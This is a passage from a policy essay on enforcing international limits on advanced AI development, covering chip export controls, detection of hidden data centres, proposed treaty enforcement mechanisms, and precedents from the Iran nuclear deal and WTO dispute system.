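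The US ended its restraint with the November 2026 rule. China said the rule violated the two leaders' understandings and warned of countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban. It had already extended the rare earth suspension, and both now run until 10 January 2027. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch" in case the next American measure goes further. Xi also has domestic reasons to avoid a confrontation before a Communist Party congress in 2027. So the US can tighten controls on China without immediate retaliation, but it can't know how far it can go before China retaliates.

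The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips. If the US cut off both completely, China would lose about 40% of the expected total. If that loss were spread evenly, every training run would take about two-thirds longer. But a government in a hurry would give its most important project all the chips it needed and let other users wait.

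China may already have enough chips for a very large training run, in which case an export ban could not stop it. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. If the 1.12 million chips attributed to China performed like H100s, a tenth of them could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, in about 26 days.

A ban would do more to restrict later runs. World capacity has been growing 3.3-fold a year, so a country with under 6% of it would have less than 2% a year later if its own stock didn't grow. China's stock would keep growing because China makes chips. To slow that growth, the US would need the Netherlands and Japan to control exports of chipmaking equipment, South Korea to control exports of memory, and Taiwan to watch who is ordering chips. A small bloc could therefore keep China behind but couldn't make it stop, and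 the bloc would risk losing Chinese materials.

### The United States

China could impose a serious economic cost on the US. The Straits Times credits China's mineral controls with helping to make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. But the earlier ban on gallium, germanium and antimony lasted almost a year without halting American AI development. Rare earth controls would hurt carmakers and weapons manufacturers more widely. That might persuade a president to give up an AI project, but the controls wouldn't disable any data centres.

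Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could do more direct damage. If these three stopped all deliveries, after a year the US would have only about 30% of the capacity it had expected, assuming its capacity would otherwise have grown at the world's rate of 3.3-fold a year. TSMC's factories in Arizona and other American plants would make up some of the loss, but they also need foreign equipment and memory.

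In the deterrence formula used earlier, this penalty would be large, but the chance that these governments would impose it is close to zero. Taiwan and South Korea rely on the US for protection against China and North Korea, and the Netherlands relies on it through NATO. Imposing the penalty would also destroy their companies' largest AI market. Even if they acted together, the US could finish the forbidden system on the chips it already had.

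### When training becomes cheaper

These answers apply to projects that need thousands of chips. As training methods become more efficient, it takes less computing to build a system with the same abilities. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That means it fell by a factor of nearly three each year, although their uncertainty range runs from less than two to more than five. AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, so computing needs may now be falling faster.

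Consider a run of 10^24 FLOP, about three times what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020 and the strictest ceiling in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. At 40% of 10^15 operations a second each, sixteen H100s perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second:

*10^24 / (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 156 million seconds, or about five years*

A thousand H100s would need 29 days. The table shows what happens if the required computing then falls threefold or tenfold a year.

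| Years from now | 16 chips, threefold fall | 1,000 chips, threefold fall | 16 chips, tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,808 days | 29 days | 1,808 days |
| 1 | 603 days | 10 days | 181 days |
| 2 | 201 days | 3 days | 18 days |
| 3 | 67 days | 1 day | 2 days |

The number of chips needed to train larger systems would also fall. A run of 10^26 FLOP would now take 10,000 H100s about 290 days. After three years of threefold annual improvement, 370 chips could produce an equally capable system in the same time.

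Koopmanschap and Barten define an "enforcement breaking point" as the level of computing at which a control stops working. They look for it in three tasks: monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. Finding hidden chips fails first. The other two tasks get more expensive as the level of computing falls, but they should remain possible because so few companies make advanced chips.

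A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. In one test, an automated classifier recognised every data centre above that size from satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. Below 10,000 chips, sites look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings, and a site with 100 chips fits in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But they warn that a state deliberately hiding a site might conceal more than 10,000 chips.

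In the example above, three years of progress shrinks the 10^26 FLOP project from a size that satellites can usually find to one that they can't. The project also falls below the limit of about 760 H100s in the November 2026 rule. One powerful state can watch the world by satellite without anyone's permission, but checking electricity records requires help from local utilities, and inspecting buildings usually requires the host government's consent. The US would therefore need far more cooperation to find a violation, even if it could still punish one by itself.

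Cheaper training also increases the number of possible defectors. Epoch AI has not linked several million of the world's AI chips to a major owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million might remain unaccounted for after a closer search. A ban on new sales would not affect these chips.

A defector may be able to adapt an existing open-weight model, which takes far less computing than training one from scratch. Developers of these models publish the weights for anyone to download, and in late 2026 the best of them were only a few months behind the best closed models. Export controls can limit how many copies a defector runs, but they can't recall a file that people in many countries have already saved. An agreement would have to stop dangerous models from being published. The developers of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so that would depend more on Beijing than on Washington.

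## Who would judge and punish under the proposed AI agreements?

Researchers have written a great deal about how to count chips and inspect data centres, but much less about who would act against a state that broke the rules. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the fullest answer in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every intellectual task) until it can be made safe.

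Three other proposals are specific enough to compare with theirs. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would set up a large international agency. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) would rely on rival states' threats to sabotage each other's projects. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify countries and that members restrict trade with those that fail.

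| Proposal | Who detects | Who judges | Who punishes | Treatment of non-parties | Check on the enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | US and Chinese intelligence, inspectors | US and China, by consensus | Any member | No AI chips, and attack as a last resort | Review afterwards, by consensus |
| Book's draft treaty | New agency | Council of 15 states, by majority | Members | No AI chips | No state has a veto |
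| Mutual sabotage | Each state's spies | Each state for itself | Any state able to | Same as everyone else | Fear of escalation |
| Certification | International organisation | The same organisation | Members' customs officers | Limits on trade in AI goods and chips | Members need certificates too |

### The US-China draft

The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a limit that dozens of models had already passed by mid-2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval, and smaller ones do not. Developers may use older models that exceed the limit but may not give them more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.

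Within 120 days, members must declare every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and open it to monitoring. Large data centres can stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters may have to move their chips into a larger site. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. The five-year estimate given earlier assumed slower, more precise arithmetic. The draft also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips, because such advances would let developers build more capable systems every year without exceeding a fixed limit on computing.

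The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is aiming at superintelligence, so the accuser wouldn't have to prove what a violator was trying to build. Research would be harder to judge, because a technical body would have to decide which projects are forbidden and update its criteria as the field changed.

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit others. The council would act only by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the technical body's director-general could change the training limits at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Each training run in the middle band would also need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector on site, so either government could stop a medium-sized run by, say,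 a French company.

A member that suspects a secret project can ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice. The host must open the site within 24 hours, but only after the council has agreed by consensus, so the US and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it, and the accused state has no vote. Even so, no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so a better voting rule may not be enough.

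The draft relies on more than the council. The US and China would keep watching each other with satellites and spies, and the technical body would have to give both governments everything it learned. Members would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which is sensible because a secret project needs skilled staff, and some of them may be frightened of what they are building.

When one member accuses another, the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the accuser isn't satisfied, the council can take up the case. It can order closer monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force. A process that takes days would be much faster than the IAEA board's, which took almost fifteen months to report Iran to the Security Council. But the draft makes no exception to the consensus rule when a council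 member is the accused, so that member could block action against itself. The procedure would therefore probably fail against the two states most able to build superintelligence, though it would work against Brazil or Germany.

### Who may attack

Article XII is therefore the most important part of the draft. It allows any member with credible evidence of a forbidden project to take "Protective Actions" against it, whether or not the state responsible has joined. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in an emergency, the member should first try measures such as trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must state publicly what it is attacking and when it will stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate.

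One government could therefore find the evidence, decide it was good enough and carry out the punishment. The council reviews the attack afterwards, but an attacker that sits on the council can block a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues accept much of this. They write that no agreement can stop a state from taking action it considers necessary for its security, and they think spelling out the threat makes it a better deterrent.

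They are probably right that it would deter more cheating, because a violator would have to fear the most determined member instead of the most reluctant one. But mistaken attacks would become more likely for the same reason. If ten members could attack, and each had an independent 2% chance a year of misreading the evidence badly enough to do so, the chance of at least one mistaken attack would be about 18% a year. A state that might be bombed even if it complied would also have less reason to comply.

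The legal basis for attacking non-parties is weak because they have not agreed to allow such attacks. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and many international lawyers deny that it covers threats that are not imminent. If Russia stayed outside the agreement and an American missile destroyed one of its data centres, Russia would have a good legal case against the strike and could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

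### Staying out and leaving

States outside the agreement could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them, but they could still rent computing power in members' monitored data centres. Members could keep their chips and existing models, and keep using both, which would give states a reason to join. Taiwan could take part without joining, much as it accepts IAEA inspections without belonging to the NPT.

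Scher and colleagues expect nearly every country to follow the US and China, with sanctions for those that hesitate. That is plausible for most countries, given who controls the supply of chips. They estimate that if the US stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

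A member can leave on twelve months' notice, compared with three under the NPT, but it must hand over or disable its large clusters of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, and it remains open to attack afterwards. For the United States, this would mean dismantling its AI industry, which no other state could force it to do without a war.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of the draft. The US and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would permanently shut down the chips. They could also make new chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing a licence. The campaign group PauseAI calls such preparations "building the pause button", since governments could make them before deciding to stop anything.

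A switch would solve the timing problem better than any sanction, because it would take away the violator's gain before the forbidden system was finished. Enforcement wouldn't require recruiting a coalition or trusting customs officers. But whoever controlled the switch could also use it in a dispute over Taiwan, and a hacker might find it. Having several governments hold the licences would protect better against misuse by one of them. However, if the rules let a single approval count, one friendly government could protect a violator by continuing to approve its chips.

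### The risk of authoritarian power

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk". It would involve gathering AI chips in fewer places, monitoring how people use them and tracking researchers' jobs. The draft also suggests interviewing researchers and placing auditors from the US and China inside high-risk organisations. A government could use such powers to silence its critics.

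They reply that doing nothing is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they argue, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They add that narrow powers, openness and supervision by several countries would limit abuse. The strength of this argument depends on how likely superintelligence is without an agreement. Someone who thinks it is decades away would be accepting the surveillance now to avoid a distant danger.

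Other members would also have little protection against the two governments in charge. The US and China could together amend the agreement without anyone else's consent. A country that objected could leave, but only by giving up its large chip clusters.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose starting without a treaty, under a system they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear strategy of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished. States would hold back because they expected this. The attacks would escalate in steps from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres and finally to strikes on targets unrelated to AI, and a state could back down at any step.

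The proposal avoids second-order free riding, because a state that fears its rival's project has its own reason to attack. It also needs no vote. It is mainly meant to deter what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which large numbers of AI systems do AI research without people.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that outsiders could not tell when a state had crossed that line, because AI takes over research gradually and a model built for ordinary programming also becomes better at building AI. Rivals would need to inspect laboratories to know when to attack, yet the proposal relies on the threat of attack to get inspectors in. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes.

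This difficulty is already arising in practice. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Companies seem to be approaching the red line in small steps, none of which would obviously justify an attack.

MIRI also doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project. Whether delay is enough depends on how much each attack destroys. Suppose a project needs 12 months of undisturbed work and a rival attacks it every six months.

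| Work destroyed by each attack | Time to finish the project |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| 3 months' work | 18 months |
| 5 months' work | 42 months |
| 6 months' work or more | Never finished |

MIRI expects each act of sabotage to do little damage, because developers can return to saved copies of a model and their chips are spread over many sites. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. If sabotage mostly delays a rival's work, a state that wants to stop it has to threaten wider destruction, which is closer to ordinary war.

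Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground easily, and that a state would lose time in the race by protecting them. They say that, under most forecasts, a recursion in which AI improves AI would take months or years to produce superintelligence, so rivals would have time to respond. They also argue that red lines can deter even when they are vague. The US, for example, has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid.

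The comparison with the power grid doesn't help much, because a government knows when its grid has lost power. A better argument is that fear of sabotage could lead governments to accept inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja describe deterrence as the "scaffolding" for enforceable agreements, since wary rivals won't stop voluntarily unless they can detect and prevent cheating. On this view, sabotage lets enforcement begin before a treaty exists. The more stable versions of their proposal also include verification.

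But the projects would have to stay vulnerable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that stability requires each side to see enough of the other's work and be able to sabotage it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became hard to sabotage by other means, deterrence would rest on missile threats alone and be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise against protecting projects in ways that a rival might see as a drastic escalation. This advice is hard to follow for a company that is also trying to stop criminals from stealing its models.

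MIRI would move the red lines back to things outsiders can see, such as chip factories and large concentrations of chips. Its own draft does this and provides for much more warning and inspection before anyone attacks, but an attack is still the last resort in both proposals.

### Keeping a lead or bargaining it away

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes to slow AI development without stopping it. The plan has three steps, which need not follow in strict order.

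Under the first proposal, each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic has committed to this and wants governments to require it of its competitors. In October it announced that six staff of the evaluator METR had such access, and that Anthropic could require narrow redactions in their reports but not veto them. Evaluators can detect and publicise a broken commitment, but a company that ignored them would risk only its reputation unless a government stepped in.

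In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on how fast AI advances. Amodei says some of this is legally difficult and needs government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree. Democratic governments could then punish their own companies in domestic courts, which is far easier than punishing a foreign state. Only the third step brings in authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible".

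The order matters because the first two steps don't bind China. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* described an earlier Amodei essay, from June 2026, as mainly calling for an alliance of democracies that would wall themselves off with supply chains and export controls. Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* objects that such a group would lack verification and legitimacy, and that a catastrophic loss of control would not stop at its borders. Amodei's third step partly meets this objection. Starting with democracies is also practical because their governments already have authority over most of the leading companies.

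Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and action against Chinese laboratories that train their models on the outputs of American ones. These measures could secure democracies a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would give the US "significant leverage" over China on AI governance and trade. The paper supports talks on safety but argues that they are most likely to succeed when the US is far ahead.

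The paper cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also identifies foreign data centres as a gap in the controls, which the US tried to close with its November 2026 rule. Anthropic's view of what helps diplomacy may be biased because it would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, but that doesn't make the view wrong.

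A US lead in AI can create leverage only if China expects to gain something by cooperating. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the US must be prepared to threaten "throttling", or restrictions on trade, to get a deal that binds both countries.

| Outcome | Value to China |
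|---|---|
| It races under present restrictions | 6 |
| It races under much tighter restrictions | 3 |
| It accepts a deal that keeps it in second place | 2 |
| It accepts a deal that leaves it room to catch up | 5 |

Without a threat, China does better by racing than by accepting either deal. If it believes the threat of tighter restrictions, it accepts the deal worth 5 but still refuses the one worth 2. The threat also fails if China expects the tighter restrictions whatever it does. It would then want the deal to include relief from those restrictions, and would have to believe the US would provide it.

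The bargain conflicts with Anthropic's plan because the US has to maintain its controls to keep a lead of one to two years, but may have to relax them to win China's agreement. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes Washington facing a similar choice in December 2026, between making deals with China over the controls and enforcing them strictly, though Rhodium thinks a middle path is more likely. That path could give China enough chips to keep racing, and too little confidence in American promises for it to stop.

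Some preparation is possible before either government makes that choice. The Institute for Progress recommends using the US-China dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. Both steps would make it easier to agree later on what counts as a violation, though neither would punish anyone.

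### Multilateral alternatives

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world would eventually need something like an IAEA for superintelligence. It would inspect the largest projects, require audits and limit how companies used their systems. Such an agency is appealing because its inspectors don't work for a rival. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from an advisory board, notes that recent rules in the EU, the US and China have developers report on their own systems, but that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. An AI agency with only the IAEA's powers, however, would still have to rely on others to punish violations.

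The treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would set up a stronger agency. Every member would have one vote in its general conference. Its council would have 15 members, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, none with a veto. If all 15 voted, eight could send inspectors to an American or Chinese data centre over that government's objections.

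The great powers have refused such terms since Bernard Baruch proposed them in 1946. Scher and colleagues' draft has much of the same text and the same training limits, but it gives control to the US and China, which they say reflects "underlying geopolitical realities". That makes the two governments more likely to sign, but it also makes it less likely that anyone could act against them through the council.

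Trager and colleagues propose enforcement through trade restrictions instead of force. A new International AI Organization would certify countries that properly supervise their civilian AI companies. Members could refuse to import goods made using AI from uncertified countries and refuse to sell them AI chips. They might have to apply both restrictions to keep their own certificates. This would address second-order free riding, in which members leave punishment to others, much as the Montreal Protocol does, by giving each customs service a standing rule to follow.

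The import ban has become harder to apply since 2023, because companies now use AI to make so many products. A ban covering nearly all of a country's exports would badly hurt the importers too. Members could limit it to AI services and products that contain AI, but that would weaken the penalty. Few countries would risk a ban on all trade with the US or China over a missing certificate. The proposal also does not cover military projects.

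Better inspection would help any of these bodies, up to a point. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and programmes for whistleblowers. If each had a fully independent 50% chance of catching a given violation, at least one would catch it about 98% of the time. In the earlier example, where cheating brings a gain of 10 and the penalty is 20, a violator would still have to expect punishment in slightly more than half of detected cases to be deterred. Inspection can't create that expectation if the council needs the violator's vote to punish it.

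### Would China accept any of them?

China officially favours broad participation. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, holds that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. It opposes exclusive groups and the use of technological monopolies or one-sided coercion to hold other countries back. In July 2025 the premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies.

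Taken at face value, this rules out Anthropic's plan and any American threat of throttling, and it fits badly with a council of two. But China has a veto in the Security Council and a nuclear arsenal recognised under the NPT, and it has never offered to give up either for the sake of equality. A body that gave it the same veto as the US might suit it better than one that gave it a single vote among many.

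Some Chinese researchers have gone further than their government on enforcement. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and called for international institutions that could enforce red lines for AI while sharing its benefits widely. The signatories included Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, and Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua University. Their red lines included AI copying or improving itself without human approval, which overlaps with the dangers that Wagman's proposed pact covers.

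The MIRI draft would give China some of what it wants. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its technological lead, because both countries would have to stop at the same training limit. But American companies would keep far more chips and could run many more copies of the permitted models, so China would remain behind in the use of AI. China would also have to let American inspectors see the code and data of its medium-sized training runs, and Chatham House doubts that it would accept anything so intrusive.

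## Can the enforcer be held to its own rules?

Under most of these proposals, the states that punish violations would also decide whether to punish their own violations. Other governments have good reason to refuse such terms, because they would be giving up powerful AI systems while trusting a stronger country to do the same. If that country broke the agreement, it would usually be too strong for the others to punish. The United States has shown this twice in the past decade, by leaving the Iran nuclear deal and by disabling the World Trade Organization's appeals court, both of which it helped create.

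### The exit from the Iran deal

On 8 May 2018 President Trump ended American participation in the Iran nuclear deal and ordered that the sanctions lifted under it be reimposed. Some would return after 90 days and the rest after 180, according to the International Court of Justice's *Alleged Violations of the 1955 Treaty of Amity* (2018). In his memorandum, Trump accused Iran of twice exceeding the deal's limit on heavy water in 2016, and of declaring that it would keep inspectors out of military sites. Iran had exceeded the 130-tonne limit by less than a tonne each time and had then corrected the excess.

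In his televised address that day, Trump called the deal's expiry dates, which would have lifted limits on enrichment after 10 to 15 years, "totally unacceptable". He did not claim that Iran was violating the deal, according to UN News' *Iran deal represents ‘significant verification gain’* (2018). The next day, the head of the IAEA, Yukiya Amano, confirmed that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments (*Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano Following President Trump's Announcement*, 2018). He repeated this in November, after all the sanctions had returned (Daily Sabah's *Iran sticks to nuclear deal, IAEA says amid sanctions*, 2018).

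The European governments wanted to keep the deal, but American secondary sanctions threatened their companies with large fines or the loss of the US market (Carnegie Endowment, 2018). Trade in goods between the EU and Iran, which had recovered to €20.7 billion under the deal, fell to €5.1 billion in 2019 and €3.7 billion in 2025 (Euronews, 2026). The Europeans set up a company to get around the sanctions and later blamed Iran for its failure, according to the UK government. Iran may deserve some of the blame, but the company dealt mainly in humanitarian goods and could never have replaced the lost trade.

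Iran also went to court, under its 1955 friendship treaty with the US. In October 2018 the International Court of Justice unanimously ordered the US to let through medicine, food and parts needed for aircraft safety. The US responded by withdrawing from the treaty (Steptoe's *US Withdraws from Treaty of Amity with Iran*), even though the Senate had approved it. The Senate never approved the nuclear deal, which critics often point out made it easy for a new president to leave.

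The 2015 Iran nuclear deal gave its members very unequal remedies. Any of them could start the snapback of UN sanctions against Iran, but if the US broke its promises, Iran could only stop keeping its own. Iran waited a year after the US withdrew, then announced on 8 May 2019 that it would "stop some of Iran's measures". By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, against a limit of 3.67%, and in 2025 the Europeans used its breaches as grounds for the snapback. The consequence for the US was smaller. It lost the right to start the snapback, and its attempt to do so in 2020 failed.

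### The trade court with no judges

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a much stronger legal process. A government that thinks another has broken the trade rules can ask for a panel to judge the dispute. The losing government can appeal to the Appellate Body, which should have seven members serving four-year terms. The WTO's members adopt the final ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. This rule, known as reverse consensus, prevents the loser from vetoing the result.

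The US found another way to block rulings. Appointing appeal judges requires ordinary consensus, so one member can prevent it. From 2017 the US refused to fill vacancies, and by December 2019 the Appellate Body had too few judges to hear new appeals. Under WTO rules, members cannot adopt a panel's ruling until any appeal is finished, so a losing government can now keep a ruling from becoming binding by appealing it. The US did this in February 2026 after losing a case about its clean energy tax credits (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). Indonesia had already used the same tactic against the EU, so the harm has spread beyond American cases.

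The United States complains that the judges invented obligations, and it has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. In USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), the government argued that limits on the judges protect US sovereignty by keeping the country from being subject to rules that Congress has not approved. An AI agreement could easily produce the same complaint, because its technical body would have to keep reinterpreting the agreement's limits on AI as the technology changed. But a government that dislikes some rulings could try to narrow the court's powers without stopping every appeal.

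On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 WTO members, made the 102nd proposal to fill the vacancies on the Appellate Body, and the US refused again (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). The Trade β Blog describes reform talks as "rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement". Some members, including the EU, China and Japan, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves.

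### Why small countries can't retaliate

Even with working appeals, the WTO could not punish anyone directly. If the losing government does not change its policy within a "reasonable period", normally no more than 15 months, the winner can ask to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. The members must grant permission unless they all agree to refuse. The retaliation must be "equivalent" to the harm the violation does, and an arbitrator sets the amount if the two governments disagree. The winner cannot collect for harm done during the case, which may take more than two years.

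That rule prevents a powerful country from using a small violation as an excuse for a huge penalty. It also makes retaliation by small countries almost useless. Antigua and Barbuda complained in 2003 that American laws illegally shut out its online gambling companies, and won. It asked to retaliate by $3.44 billion a year, but in 2007 a WTO arbitrator put the harm at $21 million. The legal scholar Lorand Bartels calculated in ECDPM's *WTO Retaliation Rights for Developing Countries* that $21 million was about 4% of Antigua's exports but only 0.002% of America's.

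Restricting American services would also have hurt Antigua more than the US. Almost half of Antigua's imported services came from the US, and it told the arbitrator that its consumers would have to "scramble for replacement services at uncertain cost". The arbitrator therefore let it suspend American intellectual property rights instead, for example by selling copies of American films without paying for them, but Antigua never did so. In 2014 it complained that major economies "do not have to face the same fears and uncertainties" when they retaliate, according to IP-Watch's *Antigua Questions Efficacy Of WTO Dispute System Over IP-Related Case*. By January 2025 it thought a settlement might take "another generation" (Jamaica Observer's *Antigua believes another generation will be needed to settle WTO dispute* (2025)).

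Larger economies have done better. In 2003 the EU prepared tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods, many of them from politically important states, and President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs that had caused the dispute. Brazil won the right to retaliate against American cotton subsidies. *Optimal retaliation in the WTO* describes the formula used, which tied the amount of retaliation to the size of the subsidies. The US then agreed to pay Brazil's cotton industry $147 million a year but kept most of the subsidies.

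Bartels considers several remedies for small countries, such as letting a country that wins its case sell a bigger country the right to retaliate. But the buyer might lose that right as soon as the violator complied. Korotana's *Collective Retaliation and the WTO Dispute Settlement System* discusses having many countries retaliate together. That would hurt a large violator much more, but it brings back second-order free riding, since most of those countries would have suffered no harm themselves.

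### Why a strong state might accept limits

In *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, the political scientist John Ikenberry offers a reason to expect better behaviour. After winning a major war, a leading state can dominate the others, withdraw or build a lasting order. Building one is easier if the others join willingly, but they will do so only if they don't expect the leader to dominate or abandon them. Ikenberry argues that "binding" institutions provide that assurance. The leader accepts rules and gives the others a say, and in return they accept an order that favours the leader even after its power has declined.

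Suppose a dominant state can extract 3 a year from each of ten countries but must spend 2 policing each one. It keeps 10. If it accepts rules that reduce what it extracts to 2 from each country, and willing compliance lowers the policing cost to 0.5, it keeps 15. The *Conclusion* of Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) similarly argues that working through institutions made American power acceptable to other countries and helped it last.

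John Mearsheimer, a leading realist, argued against this kind of optimism in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994). He claimed that institutions reflect the distribution of power and have little effect of their own. Great powers create them to serve their interests and ignore them when those interests change. Ruggie replied that American leaders after 1945 had pursued institutional aims, including the UN, NATO and European unification, over the objections of realists at home. That is good evidence that power alone didn't determine what they built, but weaker evidence that the institutions could later restrain the US.

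The US record at the WTO offers some evidence that a powerful state takes the rules seriously, and some that it can delay complying with them. The US still regularly reports on rulings it has not fully carried out, and by April 2026 it had filed about 270 reports on a steel dispute that Japan won in 2001. A purely cynical government would be unlikely to file them. But after 25 years of reports, the US still says that it will consult Congress about changing the law.

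In *Ruling the World*, Lloyd Gruber doubts that joining an institution proves that a country benefits from it. He studies European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement, and argues that some members ended up worse off than before. In his account, they joined because the winners had "go-it-alone power", meaning that the winners would proceed without them, and being left out would have been even worse. Suppose a country receives benefits worth 5 a year with no AI agreement. If the US and China make one anyway, the country receives 3 if it joins and 1 if it stays out. It therefore joins, although it would have preferred no agreement.

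If Gruber is right, nearly universal membership of an AI agreement would be weak evidence that its enforcer was fair. Ikenberry's case for restraint would also be weaker, because the leading states wouldn't need to reassure countries that had no alternative to joining. Ikenberry's bargain depends on the other countries being able to withhold something the leading states need. Some have that leverage in AI, such as the Netherlands and Taiwan through their chip supplies, but most do not.

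### Six restraints and what they cost

Many states could authorise a penalty that only a few then carry out. This would stop the enforcers from calling any economic or political grudge a violation. The UN Security Council used this arrangement in November 1990, when it allowed willing states to drive Iraq out of Kuwait by force if Iraq had not left by 15 January. That decision took almost four months from the invasion, and a large AI training run might finish in that time. The process was also open to pressure. Yemen voted against the resolution, and the US soon cut most of its aid to Yemen. Authority is also hard to take back. In 2003 the US and Britain cited the 1990 resolution to help justify a new war against Iraq.

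The draft treaty's US-China council requires the consent of both rivals. This would protect each country and its friends from abuse by the other, but also from justified penalties. The nearest precedent is the council through which the US, Britain, France and the Soviet Union ran occupied Germany from 1945, whose decisions had to be unanimous. France blocked plans for central German administrations, each government increasingly ran its own zone, and in March 1948 the Soviet representative walked out for good. An AI council could fail in the same way, leaving each government to enforce the rules in its own sphere.

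Automatic penalties make it harder for an enforcer to spare its friends or sell exemptions. The snapback and the WTO's reverse consensus are partly automatic, since they take effect unless enough states stop them. Germany pushed for EU budget rules that would automatically fine countries for running large deficits, but the final rules required a vote at each stage. When Germany and France exceeded the limit, finance ministers voted in November 2003 to suspend the procedure against them, and neither country paid a fine.

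Automatic penalties are fast, but they can punish innocent countries. If the monitoring system had a 5% chance each year of wrongly flagging any given compliant country, it would flag, on average, two out of forty compliant countries each year. Giving flagged countries time to reply would prevent some mistakes, but a guilty government could use that time to finish its project.

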